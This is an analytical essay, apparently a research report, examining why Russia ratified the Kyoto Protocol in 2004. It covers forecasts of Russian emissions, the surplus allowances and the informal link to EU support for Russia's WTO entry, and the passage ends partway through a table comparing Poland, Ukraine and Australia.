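Illarionov's ratio of about 2.3% more CO2 for each 1% of GDP growth is the inverse of the slope (1 ÷ 0.44). Inverting the slope exaggerates the ratio unless the points lie exactly on the line. Fitting emissions growth to GDP growth directly would give about 1.6, given the chart's R² of 0.71.

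On Illarionov's line relating emissions growth to GDP growth, doubling GDP in ten years would mean emissions growing by 13.7% a year and more than tripling over the decade. The line also conflicts with his limit of 1.25% on GDP growth. Emissions could grow by about 4.5% a year and still be no higher in 2012 than in 1990, and on his line that rate corresponds to GDP growth of 3.2%.

Müller then tested whether the relationship held in other periods. For developed countries he found a ratio of 2.2 between 1990 and 2000, close to Illarionov's. For 1977 to 1987 the correlation disappeared, and the same method gave a ratio of 143 because it inverts the slope, which was almost zero. He also picked 18 countries, including Russia, Ukraine and the Czech Republic, among which higher GDP growth went with lower emissions growth. By Illarionov's method, their trend implied that doubling GDP would cut emissions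 by 45%. Müller presented this figure to show that the answer depended on the choice of countries and years, not as a forecast he believed.

One of his figures supports Illarionov's worry more than his conclusion suggests. Among all countries whose GDP grew by 6% to 8% a year between 1980 and 1998, the median ratio was 0.8. At that ratio, a Russian economy growing by 7.2% a year from 2003 would have used almost all its Kyoto allowances by 2012. Rapid growth could plausibly have consumed the surplus if Russia had used energy no more efficiently than the typical fast-growing country.

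Illarionov's institute also published forecasts with a milder assumption, that energy efficiency would improve by 2% a year. *On Costs and Benefits of Russia's Participation in the Kyoto Protocol* (Digas, Maksimov and Schrattenholzer, 2009) compares these forecasts with other Russian ones from before ratification.

| Forecast | GDP growth per year | Efficiency improvement per year | Emissions pass 1990 level |
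|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Economic Analysis | 5.0–7.2% | 2.0% | around 2010 |
| Russia's third report to the UN | 3.3–5.2% | 2.0–3.7% | 2015 at the earliest |
| Russian Regional Environmental Center | GDP doubles from 2000 to 2012 | follows the official energy strategy | not before 2020 |

Digas and colleagues ran their own model and found that Russia's emissions would pass the 1990 level before the end of 2012 only under strongly pessimistic assumptions.

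Even if emissions had passed the 1990 level in 2010, the institute's date, Russia would not have become a large buyer of allowances. Kyoto limited total emissions for 2008 to 2012, so if emissions had risen steadily, the allowances left over from the first two years would have roughly covered the excess in the last two. In December 2003 Illarionov himself said that, in the government's most conservative scenario, Russia would exceed its limit from 2012. That would have left it with four years of surplus allowances to sell.

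Exceeding the limit would not have stopped growth either, since Russia could have bought allowances. If its emissions had averaged 5% above the limit, it would have needed 166 million allowances a year. At the prices modellers expected without the United States, these would have cost $0.9 billion to $2.6 billion a year. Illarionov also argued that the absence of the United States and China would leave about 2 billion tonnes of excess credits, so nobody would need Russia's. But that glut would have made allowances even cheaper for Russia to buy. Victor and colleagues had expected Russia to leave the treaty once its surplus ran out.

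Economists at Environmental Defense, an American group that campaigned for ratification, responded to the institute's August paper. Henry and Sundstrom report that these economists estimated Russia would use only 86% of its allowances even if GDP doubled by 2012, and put the probability of exceeding the target at zero. The World Bank was not campaigning for ratification, but its economists Lecocq and Shalizi also found, in *Will the Kyoto Protocol affect growth in Russia?*, that Russia would keep a net surplus even with very high growth and cautious assumptions about efficiency.

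Environmental Defense correctly predicted that Russia would have surplus allowances. Russia used only 67% of its allowances from 2008 to 2012. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) observed that Russia still had no trouble meeting targets measured from 1990.

The 2008 financial crisis makes this an imperfect test. The foreword to the study by Digas and colleagues says that the growth assumed in such forecasts never came, so events could neither prove nor disprove them. But Illarionov's forecast was already failing before the crisis. In 2007, after years of rapid GDP growth, emissions were still a third below their 1990 level. Even if emissions had grown by 5% a year from 2007, the rate implied by the institute's fastest scenario, Russia would have used only about 77% of its allowances.

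Illarionov's prediction that Russia would earn nothing from its surplus was closer to the truth. Russia had billions of allowances to sell but sold almost none of them.

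## How did EU support for WTO entry become linked to ratification?

On 21 May 2004 the European Union dropped its demand that Russia raise its domestic gas prices to world levels, and signed a deal supporting Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO). President Putin said the same day that the EU's concessions had improved Russia's attitude to the Kyoto Protocol, and Russia ratified it within six months. Most of the evidence points to an informal bargain, but the two sides never signed an agreement exchanging trade concessions for ratification, and officials on both sides denied that there was a formal bargain.

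### Promises and delays, 2001 to 2003

Russia at first promised to ratify without setting conditions. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya, in *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol*, date the commitment to a summit in October 2001, where Russia and the EU announced they would work together towards early ratification. The EU approved the treaty in May 2002. That September, at the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg, Prime Minister Mikhail Kasyanov said that Russia would ratify "in the very near future". But his deputy economy minister, Mukhamed Tsikanov, said at the same summit that Russia might not ratify, because it no longer had an economic interest in the treaty.

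Russia had still done nothing by March 2003, when the EU's environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, went to Moscow to press for action. That summer Russia's economy minister suggested that Putin hold out on Kyoto until Russia had a guarantee of WTO membership, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Will Not Sign the Kyoto Treaty*. The minister, German Gref, signed the trade deal with the EU the following year. The newspaper mentions his advice only in passing, but it is the earliest sign that someone in the Russian government wanted to trade ratification for WTO membership.

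On 29 September 2003 Putin opened a world climate conference in Moscow. The organisers had planned it as the first meeting of Kyoto's parties, but that could not happen until Russia ratified. Putin had just met President Bush at Camp David. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Putin Opens Door To Ratification Of Kyoto Protocol At Conference* (2003) records that delegates expected an announcement. Instead, Putin said that the government was still studying the question and would decide according to Russia's national interests. He joked that people in a warmer Russia would spend less on fur coats, then spoke about the dangers of climate change. Joke Waller-Hunter, who headed the UN climate secretariat, said she had hoped for a date for ratification.

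Two weeks later, Christian Egenhofer (2003) of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, explained in *How EU can give Russia a nudge on Kyoto* why Russia might prefer to wait: "Once it ratifies, Russia loses its leverage." Russia also had little to lose by waiting, because its surplus now had few likely buyers. Parliamentary elections were due that winter and a presidential election in March 2004, so Putin had no domestic reason to hurry either.

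In December Illarionov told reporters that Russia could not ratify the treaty in its current form. He spoke after a meeting between Putin and Russian and European industrialists where the terms of WTO entry had also come up. Viktor Danilov-Danilyan, a former ecology minister, told the Los Angeles Times that the statement was most likely a bargaining move. The Moscow Times reported that Kasyanov, visiting Tokyo, was meanwhile telling his hosts that Russia was preparing to ratify.

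### What each side could withhold

A state can join the WTO only if every existing member agrees. There were 148 members in late 2004 (DW, *Russia's WTO Ambitions*, 2004). Each may also insist on its own agreement with the applicant first (DW, *EU Backs Russian Entry to WTO*, 2004). Any member could therefore hold up Russia's 1993 application. The EU mattered most because it negotiated for all 25 of its states and accounted for more than half of Russia's trade.

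By the spring of 2004 the main dispute was about gas prices. Russian factories paid about a quarter of what western Europe paid for Russian gas. The EU regarded this as an unfair subsidy to Russian producers, and its own energy-intensive industries wanted the gap closed before Russia joined the WTO. The head of the European fertilizer manufacturers' association told European Voice (2004), a Brussels newspaper, that this was their only opportunity to correct Russia's "unsustainably low gas costs". Putin had attacked the EU's "unfounded and rigid demands" on gas and electricity the previous autumn or winter. Russia argued that cheap energy was a natural advantage of having so much of it.

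Aslund (2004), an outside economist, argued in *Kyoto could be Russia's ticket to Europe* that Russia had the stronger case. He pointed out that gas had no single world price because it is so expensive to transport. Suppliers everywhere charge different customers different prices, and the EU had not deregulated its own gas market. He also thought Russia was barely subsidising gas even at its low domestic price. In his view, the EU could fairly ask only that the price cover all the costs of supply.

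Russia could keep the Kyoto Protocol from taking effect, and ratifying it would cost Russia little. Aslund argued that the decision was purely about foreign policy for Putin, who could do a favour for either the United States or the EU. The United States had hardly anything to offer in return, while the EU could remove the largest obstacle to Russia's WTO membership.

### The agreement of 21 May 2004

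Gref and Pascal Lamy, the EU's trade commissioner, signed the agreement at an EU-Russia summit in Moscow. Business Recorder reports that the two sides had started six years earlier with 160 disputed points and still had three or four left a few hours before the summit, and that most of the haggling was over gas.

*Afspraak met EU brengt Rusland dichter bij lidmaatschap WHO* (2004), published on a Dutch politics website, gives the terms in English ("WHO" is the Dutch abbreviation for the WTO). Its gas prices match those that AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004) attributes to a statement by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The table compares these prices with the export price AFP gives and with the compromise Aslund had proposed in April, rises of about 20% a year over five to six years.

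| Gas price | Dollars per 1,000 cubic metres |
|---|---|
| Russian industry, May 2004 | 27–28 |
| Russian industry, agreed for 2006 | 37–42 |
| Russian industry, agreed for 2010 | 49–57 |
| Russian industry after Aslund's proposed rises | about 68–82 |
| Western Europe, for Russian gas, 2004 | 110 |

The agreed gas price for 2010 was about double the starting price, a rise of about 10% to 13% a year, but only half of what western Europe was already paying. Russia therefore got better terms than Aslund had suggested, even though he was sympathetic to its case. The schedule was set in fixed dollar amounts, whereas Russia's long-term export contracts followed the price of oil. If oil prices rose, the gap between what Russian and European factories paid for gas could widen even if Russia kept to the schedule.

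The agreement required the industrial price to cover costs, profits and the investment needed to develop new gas fields. According to the agreement, the planned increases were in line with Russia's own energy strategy, so Russia had promised the EU roughly what it already intended to do. Alexei Moiseyev, an economist at the Moscow investment bank Renaissance Capital, said of the deal as a whole, "The things they gave up they were planning to give up anyway." He was speaking to Digges (2004), who was reporting for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona.

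Russia did make other commitments on trade:

- Average tariff ceilings of 7.6% on industrial goods, 11% on fish and 13% on farm products, with import quotas for meat and poultry worth about €600 million a year.
- Market access in services including telecommunications, finance, transport and construction. Russia had until 2007 to open its telecommunications market.
- An overhaul, by 2013 at the latest, of the fees it charged European airlines for flying over Siberia.
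- Access for independent firms to its state-run oil and gas pipelines, though Russia refused to end the export monopoly of Gazprom, the state-dominated gas company.

The Economist (2004) called the gas terms "a big win for Russia" and wondered what the EU had received for its "sudden generosity". According to the headline of Agence Europe's *Satisfaction after agreement on WTO accession, although unlikely before 2006* (2004), the EU had failed to get what it wanted on energy but had got Putin to speed up ratification.

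It is unclear how much the EU conceded at the summit itself. Most reports compared the outcome with the EU's demand for world gas prices. But on 13 May, eight days earlier, Lamy's spokeswoman had asked only that industrial users pay a price covering production costs and a minimum profit. The final agreement met that request and added the cost of new gas fields. The EU had therefore dropped its demand for world prices, at least in public, before its leaders arrived in Moscow. If it made the gas concession in exchange for Russia's support for Kyoto, the two sides had probably reached an understanding by early May.

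### From the summit to ratification

Putin told the press conference after the summit that the EU had "met us halfway" on the WTO and that this was bound to improve Russia's attitude to Kyoto. He promised to speed up ratification but would not give a date. He said he still had concerns about Russia's obligations and could not be "100 percent" sure of the outcome, because ratification was up to parliament.

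Four months passed before the cabinet decided, on 30 September, to send the treaty to the Duma, the lower house. It did so a week later. RFE/RL's *Trading Hot Air For WTO Support*, an analysis by the American-funded broadcaster, describes what followed. The chairman of the Duma's foreign affairs committee said three committees would have to report and could not finish before the end of the year. Another chairman expected the work to take until spring 2005. On 12 October Putin made it known that he hoped the coming debate would reflect Canada's support for ratification, and the committees then endorsed the treaty one after another.

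The Duma approved ratification on 22 October by 334 votes to 73, after two hours of discussion. The Federation Council, the upper house, approved it on 27 October by 139 votes to 1. Henry and Sundstrom date ratification to 5 November, while Douma and Ratsiborinskaya date Putin's approval to 4 November.

This speed suggests that Putin's caution in May was tactical. Parliament could legally have refused to ratify, but his supporters dominated it and it acted as soon as he wanted. By refusing to guarantee ratification, he kept some leverage after the EU had signed.

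He could still use that leverage. RFE/RL reports that most analysts linked the hurry in October to Russia's wish to join the WTO quickly. Russia had another summit with the EU due on 11 November and was about to sign agreements with several Asian and Pacific WTO members.

### The evidence for a bargain

Günter Verheugen, the EU's enlargement commissioner, described the exchange almost four months before it happened. On 28 January 2004 he told a committee of the German parliament that Russia seemed to want a link between the WTO talks and Kyoto. According to minutes translated by Douma and Ratsiborinskaya, he said that Russia saw this more as a political package than as a formal condition. DW's *Fresh Bid to Secure Russian Signature to Kyoto* (2004) quotes him as understanding it to be "an attempt to get us to relax some of our demands". He expected both issues to move in the first half of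 the year. This is strong evidence because Verheugen was a senior EU official and spoke before the outcome was known.

Agence Europe (2004) reported that in February the environmental group Friends of the Earth asked Lamy to suspend the accession talks until Russia ratified. Aslund's article of 6 April in the *International Herald Tribune* proposed the exchange in nearly its final form. Russia would commit itself to higher gas prices and to Kyoto, and the EU would accept its entry to the WTO. They would conclude the deal at the May summit. Officials on both sides could easily have read the article. It shows that the idea was circulating six weeks before the summit, but not that anyone acted on it.

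Shortly before the summit, Sergei Yastrzhembsky, Putin's envoy to the EU, came close to stating a condition for ratification. Henry and Sundstrom quote him as saying that Russia wanted to see its interests "welcomed and satisfied in different spheres", with the WTO as an example. Their source is a newspaper report from 20 May, the day before the deal.

The most specific account comes from Alexander Golub, an economist at Environmental Defense. He told Henry and Sundstrom in 2005 that his organisation had acted as a go-between, suggesting to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU stopped insisting on world gas prices. Golub had an interest in crediting his own group, and Henry and Sundstrom report no confirmation from the Commission. But he named the demand that the EU dropped, and an intermediary would explain how the two sides could reach an understanding without discussing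 it in the trade talks.

A Russian political analyst, Boris Makarenko, went further and wrote that the EU and Russia had agreed on the exchange in advance. RFE/RL repeats this claim without saying what he based it on.

However, EU officials told The Economist that the Russians had never raised Kyoto as a bargaining chip. Putin denied a formal bargain but said the EU's flexibility would help. Before the summit, a Kremlin source had said Kyoto would not be on the agenda. Illarionov kept attacking the treaty afterwards, and Putin's annual address to parliament that week did not mention the deal with the EU.

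These denials are probably accurate in a narrow sense. Russian trade negotiators may never have mentioned Kyoto to their EU counterparts if the message came through Putin's envoy, political contacts of the kind Verheugen mentioned, and Environmental Defense. Both sides also had reasons to keep the issues formally separate. The EU would have found it awkward to tell its fertilizer makers that it had given up their demand for the sake of a climate treaty, and an explicit link would have made it harder for Putin to claim that Russia was ratifying the treaty on its merits.

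The most likely account, then, is an informal exchange in which each side knew what the other expected but neither had a written agreement to enforce. It is still unclear how much the trade deal mattered to Putin's decision. Jacques Sapir, a French economist who wrote about Russia for an oil-industry magazine, predicted in July 2004 that Russia would ratify by the end of the year, but thought the WTO was probably a minor factor.

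### Would dearer gas have done more for the climate?

Paying world prices for gas would have given every Russian factory a reason to use less of it. The EU therefore arguably gave up a measure that would have reduced Russian emissions in return for ratification of Kyoto, which did not require Russia to cut them.

Russia had a lot of energy to save. In the World Oil column *Russian efficiency gains could free up exports* (2004), Sapir identifies industry as the main source of waste and says that Russia used four times as much energy as France or Germany to cast a ton of iron. As an illustration, if Russian industry used about 2% less gas for every 10% rise in its price, the agreed increase to 2010 would cut its gas use by about 12%, and an increase to the export price of $110 would cut it by about 24%.

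The EU came closest to replying in the published terms, which state that higher domestic energy prices would encourage Russia to use energy more efficiently and were therefore "mutually supportive of the Kyoto goals". This defends the increase that the EU obtained, but by the same reasoning a larger one would have helped more. According to Digges, Richard Wright, who headed the EU's delegation in Moscow, made a different argument that week, saying that ratification could bring substantial investment in gas-saving infrastructure.

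The criticism is right about Russia's own emissions, although some power stations and factories might have switched from gas to coal, which produces more carbon dioxide. It is weaker as an argument against the deal, because the EU probably could not have secured world prices. Putin had ruled them out, and Aslund warned that Russia might stay outside the WTO if the EU insisted on them. Also, the EU wanted Russia to ratify mainly because the limits on EU members, Japan and Canada would otherwise have had no legal force.

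### Support without membership

Russia did not join the WTO until 2012, eight years after the summit. Hardly anyone in 2004 expected it to take so long. Aslund thought a deal in May could bring Russia in by the end of the year. Lamy considered entry unlikely before 2006, and The Economist expected it in late 2005 or 2006 if Russia could win over the other members. The United States, which wanted Russia to act against music and software piracy, had not finished its own talks with Russia when Bush and Putin met in February 2005. The White House's *Joint Statement by President Bush and President Putin on Russia's Accession* (2005) set a goal of completing them that year.

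The EU could deliver only its own consent to Russia's WTO entry. Its signature removed the objections of 25 members at once, as its representative at the WTO pointed out, but the organization had more than 120 others. Russia fulfilled its side completely by ratifying Kyoto. The treaty came into force within three months, and Russia could no longer threaten to block it. The EU kept some influence over Russia's entry after May 2004, because WTO members still had to settle the final terms together. Russia therefore bore most of the risk that the exchange would disappoint.

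Waiting for WTO membership before ratifying would hardly have worked. Russia did not join until 2012, so Kyoto would not have taken effect until its first commitment period was almost over, and Russia's surplus allowances would have been useless. Russia could instead have asked for a benefit that the EU controlled. In 2003, Egenhofer had proposed admitting credits from emission-cutting projects in Russia to the EU's emissions market from 2005 rather than 2008. That would have been worth far less than WTO membership, but no third country could have delayed it.

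The gas concession did not permanently settle how Russia would price its gas. When Russia was about to join the WTO, The Moscow Times (2011) reported that the entry conditions required it to gradually introduce market prices for industrial users but let it keep regulating prices for households. Russia's chief negotiator said the country would keep the ability to set pricing formulas for the "indefinite future".

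In 2011 Russia gave notice that it would not accept a target for Kyoto's second period. Morena Skalamera, a researcher at Harvard, argues in openDemocracy's *Climate policy according to Gazprom* that after Russia entered the WTO nothing remained to keep it on board. Russia had not yet joined when it gave notice, but the EU had long since given the support it had to offer.

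## Did the surplus buy Russia's ratification?

The surplus made joining Kyoto almost free for Russia, and without it Russia would probably have stayed out. But the prospect of selling the allowances does not seem to have persuaded Russia to ratify. The allowances had few likely buyers by 2004, and Russia held out for two years until the EU offered something else. In other countries, lenient targets did not generally lead to earlier ratification than strict ones, which fits this reading, though the evidence is weaker than it first looks.

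### What Russia had to weigh

A government gains by ratifying a treaty now if

P − C + S + R > V

Here P is the income it expects from selling allowances, and C is the cost of complying. S is the value of any side payments, benefits outside the treaty that other states offer to win its participation. R is the gain in reputation. V is the value of its best alternative, which may be to stay out for good or to wait.

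Most states had little to gain by delaying ratification. New Zealand, for example, could not block the treaty, so nobody had much reason to offer it anything for joining. But Russia could expect better offers once the United States had withdrawn, and it would lose very little by waiting. Kyoto's allowances covered emissions from 2008 onwards, so Russia would earn about the same from them whether it ratified in 2002 or 2004. Its main risk was that the other governments would lose patience and abandon the treaty.

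Suppose joining now is worth 3 to Russia and never joining is worth 0. If Russia can hold out for a year and still join afterwards, and it sees an 80% chance that holding out will win a concession worth 5, waiting is worth about 7 (3 plus 80% of 5). Russia would therefore wait, even though it prefers joining now to never joining.

"The surplus bought Russia's ratification" can mean either that the surplus brought C down to about zero, so Russia no longer had an economic reason to refuse, or that P was the payment and Russia ratified in order to sell its allowances. The two meanings are easy to confuse because the same allowances would have both effects, but the evidence for them is very different.

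### Was the income the payment?

In 1997 Russia's negotiators cared about selling allowances. Wickwire (1997) explained in *Climate Change*, a cable reporting the Kyoto results to American embassies, that Russia, Ukraine and New Zealand would agree only to hold their emissions at the 1990 level, partly because governments had not fully agreed on trading. The United States hoped to form a trading group that would give it preferential access to cheap emission cuts in Russia and Ukraine, so Russia left Kyoto with surplus allowances and a likely buyer for them.

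Andonova, a political scientist who has studied Russian climate policy, notes that Russia at first opposed any numerical limits under the climate convention, but that Kyoto's terms gave it a "significant economic stake" in joining. The surplus may well explain why Russia accepted a target in 1997. Ratification was a separate decision, which Russia made after the United States, the likely buyer of its surplus, had rejected the protocol.

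Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol in November 2004, almost seven years after the Kyoto conference. The first four years of that delay are weak evidence that the surplus mattered little to Russia, because governments did not settle the rules for trading and forest credits until November 2001, and EU members also waited for them. The period after May 2002, when the EU approved the treaty, is a fairer test. The surplus was available throughout, but Russia took another two and a half years to ratify. The main change in that time was the EU's concession on gas prices and WTO entry, and Russia ratified within six months of it.

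The delay shows that the surplus was not enough to secure ratification while Russia expected a better offer. Russia could still have valued the income, since it may have been sure of that money and held out for more.

Russian officials took the potential income from allowance sales into account. Digges reports that Mukhamed Tsikanov, the deputy economy minister, admitted that the treaty's economic value to Russia had fallen after the American withdrawal, "but it does exist". AFP's *Russia demands investment guarantees before ratifying Kyoto protocol* (2003) reports that in September 2003 a source close to Putin's administration said Russia wanted specific investment projects and a guarantee that its western partners would buy its allowances "for a precise sum". Putin had asked several European countries in June to draw up a mechanism for such sales and had received no answer. If Europe waited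 for Russia to ratify without proposing projects, the source said, "it will wait a long time".

This briefing is the best evidence that Russia wanted the surplus to be its payment for ratifying. Observers abroad took the demand seriously. In *Kyoto Protocol as a Diplomatic Issue*, a commentary for a Japanese research institute, Soeya (2003) described Russia as openly treating ratification as an economic matter and expected Japan to rely heavily on Russian allowances. But the anonymous official at the briefing may have been bargaining, and also linked ratification to WTO membership.

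Russia ratified thirteen months later without the guarantee it had asked for. The trade deal of May 2004 contained no promise to buy allowances, and European governments remained reluctant to pay for emission cuts that had come from economic collapse. If Russia ratified in order to sell its allowances, it did so with little assurance that anyone would buy them. The WTO concession was easier for the EU to offer because it required no money from governments, although European industry lost an advantage.

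### Foreign policy and image

Henry and Sundstrom give the most detailed explanation of Putin's decision. They interviewed fourteen people in Moscow and Washington, mostly in the summer of 2005, including ministry officials, a member of parliament, environmental campaigners and business representatives. They conclude that Putin ratified mainly to gain in other areas of foreign policy and to improve Russia's image, and that income from allowances mattered less.

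One argument that the surplus did not buy ratification is that the money was small. Viktor Danilov-Danilyan, the former ecology minister, wrote that what Russia could earn from allowances and investment projects was "of no interest to the authorities". The economist Yuri Safonov, who supported ratification, said the benefits looked small beside Russia's income from oil. The economist Bjart Holtsmark expected high allowance prices to reduce Russia's oil and gas revenue, so a higher price would also raise Russia's costs.

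The rest of their case concerns Europe. In September 2003 the French president, Jacques Chirac, told Putin that ratification would give Russia's partnerships with Europe "enhanced legitimacy". The Russian branch of the environmental group WWF asked its European offices to get Chirac and the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, to press Putin personally. Several interviewees thought Putin wanted to show that Russia belonged with Europe and could act independently of Washington. Shortly before ratification, Gref, the economy minister, described it as mainly a symbolic step to improve Russia's image.

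Gref's explanation is hard to trust. He had reportedly advised Putin to hold out for WTO membership and had then signed the deal with the EU, so he had reason to prefer a public account that did not mention a bargain. Image, like the surplus, also fails to explain the timing, because Russia could have improved its reputation by ratifying in 2002, when Kasyanov promised to do so. Henry and Sundstrom recognise this and argue that image became decisive only when combined with the WTO offer.

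Their evidence about Putin himself is indirect. None of their named interviewees worked in the presidential administration, and they admit that the details of the decision remain "somewhat opaque". Some interviewees also had an interest in the account they gave. WWF's climate coordinator, for example, credited his organisation's international network with the result, much as Golub credited Environmental Defense.

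Other evidence supports the emphasis on foreign policy. Illarionov, who had more reason than anyone to call ratification an economic blunder, said it would damage Russia's interests, but according to Bellona he also called it a necessary political decision. *A great ecological power in global climate policy?* (2010) examined 394 articles on climate policy in five Russian daily newspapers from 2000 to 2004. The share that discussed climate policy in terms of Russia's relations with the EU rose from 7% in 2000–2002 to 18% in 2003 and 32% in 2004, though some of this increase reflects coverage of the trade talks. The articles presented climate policy in three main ways: as a chance to raise Russia's standing, as a question of national costs and benefits, and as a duty to help solve a shared problem. None clearly dominated, so the newspapers do not show that Russians saw ratification chiefly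 as a matter of prestige.

Later researchers mostly agree that environmental concern had little to do with Russia's policy. In *Russia and the post-2012 climate regime*, a briefing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Korppoo (2008) advised governments to appeal to Russia's wish for international recognition or to concrete economic interests such as energy efficiency. In *Why did Russia ratify the Kyoto protocol?*, Tipton (2008) concluded that Russia's motives were economic at first but that foreign and domestic pressures shaped the final decision.

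### Business and the ministries

Andonova's point about Russia's economic stake suggests that the surplus could also have mattered through Russian companies that expected to profit from Kyoto and might have pressed the government to ratify. A state with surplus allowances could host foreign-funded projects without making its own target harder to meet, because it could hand over credits it did not need.

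Henry and Sundstrom list the electricity monopoly UES, Gazprom, Russian Aluminum and the main business association among the supporters of ratification. Members of the National Carbon Union, a lobby group that grew out of a government working group in 2002, produced more than a third of Russia's greenhouse gas emissions. The union supplied research to the economy ministry, and an official there said that business pressure had helped.

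Other companies opposed ratification, including the oil company Yukos and the mining company Norilsk Nickel, which reportedly feared stricter environmental standards in the Arctic. openDemocracy also describes a long domestic struggle in which many business groups at first resisted the treaty because they thought it would slow growth. Another weakness for supporters was that nobody had decided whether the allowances belonged to the federal government, the regions or the companies themselves, so no company could be sure of profiting from the surplus.

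The ministries did not drive the decision either. The energy ministry favoured Kyoto for most of the period because it hoped for foreign money to modernise power plants. The economy ministry became less enthusiastic in 2002, when it realised that the energy ministry might run the projects. After Illarionov publicly attacked the treaty, officials fell silent or turned against it. When Putin announced in autumn 2004 that Russia would ratify, the ministries supported him almost unanimously.

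The ministries seem to have followed Putin. Buchner and Dall'Olio's reconstruction of the domestic debate, *Russia* (2004), also found that the president played the key role. Businesses that expected to gain may have helped reassure him that ratification was safe, but they had been making their case since at least 2002, so their lobbying does not explain why he acted in 2004.

Public opinion put little pressure on Putin. In a 2003 survey arranged by Greenpeace, 81% of respondents had never heard of the Kyoto Protocol, although the survey deliberately focused on places away from the big cities.

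### Two counterfactuals

In the first hypothetical case, the EU makes the same WTO offer but Russia has no surplus, only the 11.0 billion allowances that a 1995 baseline would have given it. Nobody knew in 2004 how slowly Russia's emissions would grow. Environmental Defense estimated that if GDP doubled, emissions would equal 86% of Russia's actual allowances, or 14.3 billion tonnes. Russia would then have had to buy 3.3 billion allowances.

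At the $5.50 to $15.50 that modellers expected without the United States, those allowances would have cost $18 billion to $51 billion over the five years. The price would probably have been higher, because the models assumed Russia would be the main seller. Illarionov's warning that Kyoto would tax Russian growth would then have been broadly right.

Even with the WTO offer, Russia would probably have refused to ratify at such a cost, or asked for a great deal more. Henry and Sundstrom quote a Russian researcher, Vladimir Kotov, who judged that the benefits of joining the WTO were several times as large as any likely loss from exceeding the Kyoto target. But he was considering the actual target, which Russia was unlikely to exceed by much, and the EU could not guarantee WTO membership. *Continuity and change in Russia's climate negotiations position and strategy* (Andonova and Alexieva, 2012)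 finds that unconstrained economic growth was still Russia's main concern in climate talks years later.

However, Russia did not need all of its surplus to make joining safe. On the same high-growth estimate, about 3.1 billion of the 5.43 billion surplus allowances were insurance against emissions that an economic boom could have caused but did not. The other 2.3 billion would have been left over even if GDP had doubled. Russia could have accepted the EU's 8% cut from 1990 and still had about a billion allowances to spare. Removing the cost of joining therefore only partly explains why Russia's target was so generous.

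If Russia had had its surplus but no WTO offer from the EU, it would probably still have ratified, though perhaps later or for a different concession. In 2001, two years before the first reported sign of a WTO condition, it had promised early ratification. McLean and Stone cite Valerii Bogomolov, a senior member of the parliamentary group of Putin's party, who said Putin had told him that Russia would probably have to adopt the treaty at some point, "but neither soon, nor quickly". Bogomolov's account dates from June 2004, a month after the trade deal, so it may reflect when Putin planned to ratify more than what he thought before the EU's offer.

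Waiting would also have become less attractive as 2008 approached, because Russia's veto and allowances would both have lost most of their value. Without the WTO deal, however, Putin would have had less to show for overruling Illarionov, and the allowances still had no guaranteed buyers. The deal probably determined when Russia ratified and on what terms, but it is less clear that it determined whether Russia would ratify at all.

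### Did lenient targets speed ratification elsewhere?

McLean and Stone tested the link between targets and ratification across many countries. They drew on two-level games, a theory of how domestic politics affects international bargaining. A leader who faces a hostile parliament can demand better terms abroad, because other governments know that the parliament may reject anything worse. If this happened at Kyoto, countries where ratification looked difficult should have received more lenient targets, and lenient targets should have made ratification easier.

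To measure how lenient each country's target was, they forecast its CO2 emissions in 2010 without any climate treaty and subtracted the forecast from its limit, so a positive result means a surplus. They then used duration models to estimate how a characteristic changes the rate at which countries that have not yet ratified do so. A ratio of 2 means that a country with that characteristic ratifies at twice the rate of an otherwise similar country without it. The data run from 1997 to 2003.

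| Characteristic | Ratio, all countries | Ratio, states with Kyoto targets |
|---|---|---|
| EU member | 2.8 | 36 |
| EU applicant, approved for talks in 1997 | 2.9 | 22 |
| EU applicant, approved for talks in 1999 | 2.5 | 22 |
| Parliamentary rather than presidential system | 1.4 (not significant) | 8 |
| More lenient target, per unit of surplus | 1.00 (not significant) | 1.00 (not significant) |

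McLean and Stone found that EU members and applicants ratified far faster than other countries, while lenient targets had no detectable effect on how fast countries ratified. The result was the same when they added the forest credits from Marrakesh, and when they replaced their forecasts with actual emissions. Domestic politics did affect ratification among states with targets, where right-wing governments and governments facing an opposition majority in the lower house ratified more slowly.

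They also tested the reverse link, whether countries expected to ratify slowly received better terms. They predicted how long each country would take to ratify, using only information available in 1997, and found no such pattern. They explain this by arguing that the EU drove the whole process. Its members bargained as a bloc and ratified together, and applicants for membership had to ratify every international environmental agreement the EU belonged to.

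Russia used the threat of not ratifying to win concessions, which makes it look like an exception. But McLean and Stone argue that parliament was never a real obstacle for Putin, so his leverage did not come from domestic politics. In their view, the EU bought Russia's participation too, "albeit with a different coin".

Their findings are only modest evidence against the idea that a generous target is enough to bring a state into a treaty. The data end in 2003, so the models count Russia and Ukraine, two of the states with the largest surpluses, as not having ratified, although both did so in 2004. A longer series would show that they ratified late.

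The data also contain few independent decisions. McLean and Stone count 27 of the 36 states with Kyoto targets as EU members or applicants. The number should probably be 25, because their lists of applicants include Cyprus and Malta, which had no targets. Either way, only about ten states can be used to study the effect of a lenient target without pressure from the EU. The EU's fifteen members also coordinated their ratification, so it is closer to a single decision than to fifteen separate ones.

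The ratio of 1.00 for lenient targets is also less informative than it seems, because it is rounded to two decimals and applies to each single unit of surplus. McLean and Stone give the unit as a million tonnes of CO2, so an increase of 0.4% per unit would also appear as 1.00. Over the surplus of 520 million tonnes a year that they predict for Russia, that increase would make ratification eight times as fast. If the unit is instead a thousand tonnes, as in their other tables, rounding could hide an even larger effect. The significance tests do show that the estimated effect is tiny compared with its margin of error, but without figures for that margin, a reader cannot tell how large an effect the data rule out.

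Lenient targets could also have encouraged ratification without producing a visible correlation with ratification speed. If negotiators gave them to reluctant states, those states might have ratified as quickly as others because their targets were lenient. McLean and Stone also tested for a relationship in the other direction and found no pattern, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

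They also report that applying for EU membership made a state's terms harsher by about 295 million tonnes of CO2, after allowing for its communist past and other characteristics. Russia, Ukraine and Croatia were the only formerly communist states with targets that were neither members nor applicants at the time, so this result depends largely on how favourable Russia's and Ukraine's terms were.

### Poland, Ukraine and Australia

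Individual cases make it easier to separate the surplus from the other terms in the condition for joining.

| State | Target | Benefit offered from outside the treaty | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | −6% from an earlier base year, or 15.5% above 1990 | EU membership | December 2002 |
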